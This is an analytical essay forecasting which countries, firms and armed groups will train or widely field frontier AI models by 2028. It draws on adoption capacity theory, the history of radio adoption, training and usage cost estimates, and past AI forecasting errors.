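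The commercial scenario fits the models of 2026 better. The Pentagon buys models from companies that also serve the public, and open-weight models of similar ability follow within months. But nearly all the leading developers are still American or Chinese, although Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could also become leaders or fast followers. One possible reason, which he raised himself, is that only the wealthiest companies and countries can afford the computing power. In that case, he thought, AI may help the rich get richer even if companies develop it commercially.

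The military scenario fits what armed forces have to build around a model and cannot download, such as connections to classified intelligence, defences against deception and procedures for approving an attack. Horowitz was writing in 2018 about AI that performs one narrow task, so he could not take into account that a general-purpose model may reduce the special software a military needs. The military still has to fit such a model into a command.

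### The cost of training and the cost of use

Horowitz pointed out that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. The difference matters more now because many organizations can afford to use a frontier model but not to train one.

Leading developers rarely publish what a single model cost to train, but the cost can be roughly estimated. California's law on frontier developers applies above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run ten times larger would cost $1.4 billion. Many governments and large companies could pay either sum once. To stay near the frontier, a developer also has to keep paying for salaries, data, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers, which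 this estimate leaves out.

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale give a better idea of the total. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, as of the November 10 filing | $900.9 billion |
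| Part due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Part projected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 | $567 million |

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the amount due over the next 12 months. The company therefore has to keep growing or raise more money. Not all of its commitments are firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was conditional or could be terminated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total.

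These commitments cover serving customers as well as training, so they exceed the cost of training a model. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders while using less computing power. But $70.7 billion is more than most countries spend on defence in a year, and a state that wanted its own company like Anthropic would need customers or investors to share the cost.

The cost of using a model depends on how heavily people use it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over the same number of days.

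OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and few employees elsewhere have as much work for an AI agent to do. Still, at $600,000 per person a year, frontier models no longer look cheap by military standards. A $200 million contract would cover only 333 people. If 1 percent of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users each cost that much, the annual bill would be about $10 billion, or 1 percent of the American defence budget, and if all of them did, it would take the whole budget.

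Both use and prices will change. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson, again measures researchers' use by its value at list prices. Six more doublings would take $2,400 a day to about $154,000, so growth at that speed cannot last long. Cheaper models reduce the cost of use. In AISI's simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 1.4 percent as much as Claude Opus 4.6, though it was also less capable. At that ratio, $600,000 of use would cost $8,400.

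Financial intensity is therefore low for a chatbot, potentially high for agents that work all day, and very high for training. An organization that wants to rebuild its work around agents may need both a lot of money and the ability to change. Horowitz expects innovations that require both to spread most slowly.

### A long gestation or a sprint

Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe disagree that commercial technology makes competitors more equal. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) classifies AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies. They expect such a technology to take decades to transform armed forces, and to favour those that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers, firms and infrastructure.

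The evidence comes from the history of electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The Royal Navy's ships carried wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914, 26 years after Hertz's demonstration. The German air force had a complete set of radio equipment in 1938, after 50 years. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to fully integrate it into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Factories were slow too. American owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their plants to give each machine its own motor.

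Russia is Ding and Dafoe's example of a military without the necessary civilian base. It pioneered radio jamming against Japan in 1904 and had good electric mines, but its electrical industry relied on foreign suppliers, and its army had too few people who could use or encrypt radio. At Tannenberg in 1914, German forces learned the Russians' marching orders from their communications and captured 100,000 men. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, so Ding and Dafoe conclude that general poverty or bad military organization is unlikely to explain the electrical gap.

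The comparison is ingenious but covers only one pair of countries. Submarines need a small group of specialists, so a poor country with few educated people could field them and still fail at radio. This makes it hard to distinguish a general shortage of skills from a specific shortage of electrical engineers.

If AI's gestation takes 26 years, as radio's did, it will last until 2043. That counts from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI has an easier start, because it runs on computers and networks that most organizations already own, and a developer can improve a model for every customer overnight. GenAI.mil gained its users in about seven months. But Ding and Dafoe would not treat having an account as adoption, just as they do not treat an army's purchase of one dynamo as adoption.

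Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to spread gradually and unevenly among civilians because of habit, caution, regulation and the cost of fitting it into existing work. They treat armed forces as an exception that needs its own analysis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

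Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Lawfare, 2026) that the pressures that slow civilian adoption of AI are weak in armed forces or even encourage it. The risk of a lawsuit discourages a hospital from using an untested tool, but a military that waits may lose a war. Taxpayers pay for failed military projects, and soldiers or foreign civilians may be harmed when a weapon fails. Secrecy hides many of the mistakes that would embarrass a company. A commander can also order everyone to adopt AI at once. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon threatens to review the resources of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and Sullivan finds nothing comparable among firms.

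Sullivan's most striking example is the Israeli military, which used the targeting tools Lavender and Habsora to go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase if sustained for a year. This is strong evidence that a military can put AI at the centre of a core task in wartime. It doesn't show that the targets were correct, which Sullivan says outsiders cannot determine. The tools are also specialized systems rather than frontier models.

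Sullivan explains well why armed forces start using AI sooner than hospitals or banks, but he says less about whether they finish adopting it sooner. The US Navy had wartime incentives and the power to give orders, yet it took 15 years to adopt radio, and it needed the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to complete the change. The Pentagon now has similar orders, but it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Ding and Dafoe can be right about when AI transforms an armed force even if Sullivan is right about when the force begins to use it.

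Horowitz worries about the gap between these two stages. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he rejected the assumption that "technical breakthroughs are the same thing as government adoption". He feared that American companies would lead in AI while their government fell behind in using it, because of its old bureaucracy, its budgeting and relations between Congress and the president. China might reach the same capability later but adopt it faster. In 2018 he had compared this risk to the Royal Navy's experience with the aircraft carrier.

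The first half of his worry has come true, since American companies lead. The evidence on the second half is mixed. American forces used Claude in a war within about a year of the Pentagon's first contracts with frontier developers. There is no public evidence that China has done anything similar, but China has not fought a war in which outsiders could have observed it.

### Whether AI agents can do the work of adoption

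Arguments for slow adoption assume that people must do the work of fitting AI into an organization. AI agents may soon do much of it. They can write the software that connects a model to old databases, convert files, test the result and teach staff to use it. If they do this well, a rigid organization might be able to buy agents instead of becoming more flexible, and adoption capacity theory would explain less about which organizations can field AI.

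OpenAI's experience partly supports the objection. According to OpenAI, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. Connecting a model to a hospital's or an army's old software may be more like the complex coding. Still, another doubling like the one between March and October would remove most of this technical obstacle.

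AI can also reduce the training that people need. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that elite Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 percent of the time, while average pilots manage perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance over the last stretch of the flight, he said, the hit rate exceeds 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. These figures come from people who fly and build the drones, so they may overstate the benefit. If they are roughly right, software has replaced months of practice, and an army can use the weapon without first changing how it trains people.

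But most office and headquarters work, unlike a drone's final approach, is not a self-contained task. Suppose it takes a year to connect a model to an organization's records and change the work around it. Programming and testing take seven months, and getting permission, deciding who answers for mistakes and changing people's jobs take the other five. If agents do the technical part ten times faster, the project still takes 5.7 months, and it would take five even if they did that part instantly.

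Agents cannot shorten those five months in the same way, because the delay comes from people who have the right to refuse. An agent could have designed an excellent radio network for the US Navy in 1899, but the captains would still have resented it. The official who could not use AI inside a Pentagon inbox needed permission more than programming. Data can be just as hard to obtain, because an agent may be able to find and read a file without having the right to do so. An ally may share intelligence on condition that nobody passes it on, and a patient may have agreed to one use of a medical record but not another.

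Someone also has to answer for the result. A court can punish a commander for an unlawful attack or order a company to pay damages, but it cannot punish software. A manager who will be blamed for an agent's mistake has good reason to check its work, which takes time. Even at OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title as the November one.

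Leaders can delegate some of this authority in advance, for example by letting an agent use every database on a network without asking. Adoption would then be faster, but people would have fewer chances to catch mistakes. Giving agents such permissions, and getting departments to accept them, still takes organizational capital. Agents therefore seem likely to reduce the need for engineers sooner than the need for people who can change an institution. That would weaken Ding and Dafoe's argument about a broad base of engineers more than Horowitz's argument.

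### How wrong past forecasts have been

Recent forecasts have consistently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro a test of programming.

| What people predicted | Forecast | Result |
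|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

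Forecasts of AI capabilities had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. Forecasts of AI use were much more accurate, and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment or national income by now.

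Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual result was 40.7 percent. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60 percent and the best model scored 72.6 percent. Their largest error was on a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. The end of 2028 is two years away, so it is safer to expect errors as large as Todd's.

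These errors set the width of the ranges below. FrontierMath results were almost three times Todd's forecast, while the use of AI at work was about 1.4 times what most people expected. Each range therefore takes the central estimate for the less likely outcome and divides and multiplies it by three for training a model, or by 1.4 for fielding one, with some rounding. This is only a rule of thumb, because test scores are not probabilities. The ranges extend in both directions because faster progress also speeds up the leaders, so it does not necessarily help a follower.

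### The forecast to the end of 2028

A state counts as training a frontier model if a developer based there releases a model no more than nine months behind the best public model on Epoch AI's scale. A state's armed forces count as fielding frontier models widely if most of their main commands rely on one every week for a core task, such as planning or intelligence, and have stopped doing that task the old way. The same test applies to the main departments of a firm and the main units of an armed group. Anything less counts as isolated use, even if many people have accounts.

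The ratings and percentages are judgements made for this reference, not measurements. In rows that cover a group, they apply to a typical member. Confidence reflects how much direct evidence there is about each adopter.

| Adopter | Money | Organizational capital | Trains a frontier model | Fields them widely | Most likely outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Medium | Over 95% | 35–70% | Trains and fields widely | Medium |
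| China | High | Medium | 70–95% | 25–50% | Trains, isolated military use | Low |
| Ukraine | Low | High | Under 5% | 30–55% | Isolated use | Medium |
| Israel | Medium | High | 2–15% | 45–70% | Fields widely | Low |
| Wealthy middle powers | Medium | Medium | 2–20% | 20–35% | Isolated use | Low |
| Gulf states | High | Low | 2–20% | 15–30% | Isolated use | Low |
| Large firms outside the AI industry | High | Medium | Under 5% | 25–50% | Isolated use | Medium |
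| AI-native startups | Low | High | Under 5% | 85–95% | Fields widely | Medium |
| Armed groups | Low | Mixed | Under 1% | About 5% | Isolated use | Low |

The United States has the money, the suppliers and an order from its leaders. Its odds of fielding frontier AI widely are still only slightly better than even, because its military commands would have to change procedures within two years and have few people to test what they adopt. China is almost as likely to train a frontier model, but its military use is much harder to predict because there is little evidence about the PLA's daily work. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that autocracies would be keen to hand decisions to algorithms because they do not trust their people. Such a government may strongly want the technology and still keep junior officers from adapting it.

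Ukraine scores high on organizational capital because soldiers, volunteers and small firms have worked together to adapt its weapons during the war. But they have mostly applied that skill to small models aboard drones, and heavy use of frontier models would compete with ammunition for money. Israel has used AI in a core military task and has more money per soldier. It would depend mainly on foreign developers for frontier models, and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how a dispute over terms can force a military to replace a supplier.

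Wealthy middle powers, such as Australia, Canada and many European states, have small populations and expensive labour, and often struggle to recruit soldiers. Horowitz therefore expected them to welcome machines that could do some of the work. But he also cites research on the Irish army after independence, which found that armed forces often copy stronger ones even when doing so does not suit them. If a small military waits to see what the Pentagon does with AI, the Pentagon's delays would slow it down too.

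The Gulf states are a test of how far wealth can help a country field frontier AI. Sullivan names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries racing to adopt military AI. They could pay for a large training run, but would have to attract many of the engineers and secure a supply of advanced chips. Bayer's bachelor's thesis, *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI* (2023), criticizes adoption capacity theory for assuming that spending turns into innovation. This is unfair to the theory as a whole, since half of it concerns organizational capital, but it is a useful warning about a country whose only strength is money. One well-funded Gulf state might do much better than its neighbours.

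Large firms have the money and specialists to start using AI, but often use it only lightly. AI-native startups have little existing work to replace, and by definition most already rely on AI, so their high score is weak evidence of how well other organizations can change. A few startups with billions of dollars from investors may well train frontier models, but the typical startup will rent them.

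The evidence is weakest for armed groups. A young group with loose routines may adopt new methods quickly, as Horowitz found with suicide bombing, and it can run an open-weight model without a developer's permission. But hiding from the police makes it hard to share data and computers across the group. Isolated use could still be dangerous, because one member with a capable model might not need the others' help.

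### Observations that would refute the forecast

Some results would show that particular ratings were wrong, and others would count against the reasoning behind them.

- If several middle powers or Gulf states each train a frontier model by the end of 2028, the cost and difficulty of training are smaller barriers than the table assumes.
- If the Pentagon can still report only accounts and messages by then, and most commands plan and analyse as they did in 2026, the forecast for the United States was too optimistic.
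- If Chinese military documents or an actual conflict show that most PLA commands rely on frontier models, the rating of China's organizational capital was too low, or the rating matters less than it should.
- If Gulf armed forces field the models widely before Israel's do, money matters more than organization.
- If old, large firms with little record of experiments or staff training change their work as thoroughly as AI-native startups, agents have supplied much of what organizational capital used to provide.

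The last result would be the most damaging to adoption capacity theory. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to measure each firm's organizational capital now, before anyone knows which firms will succeed.
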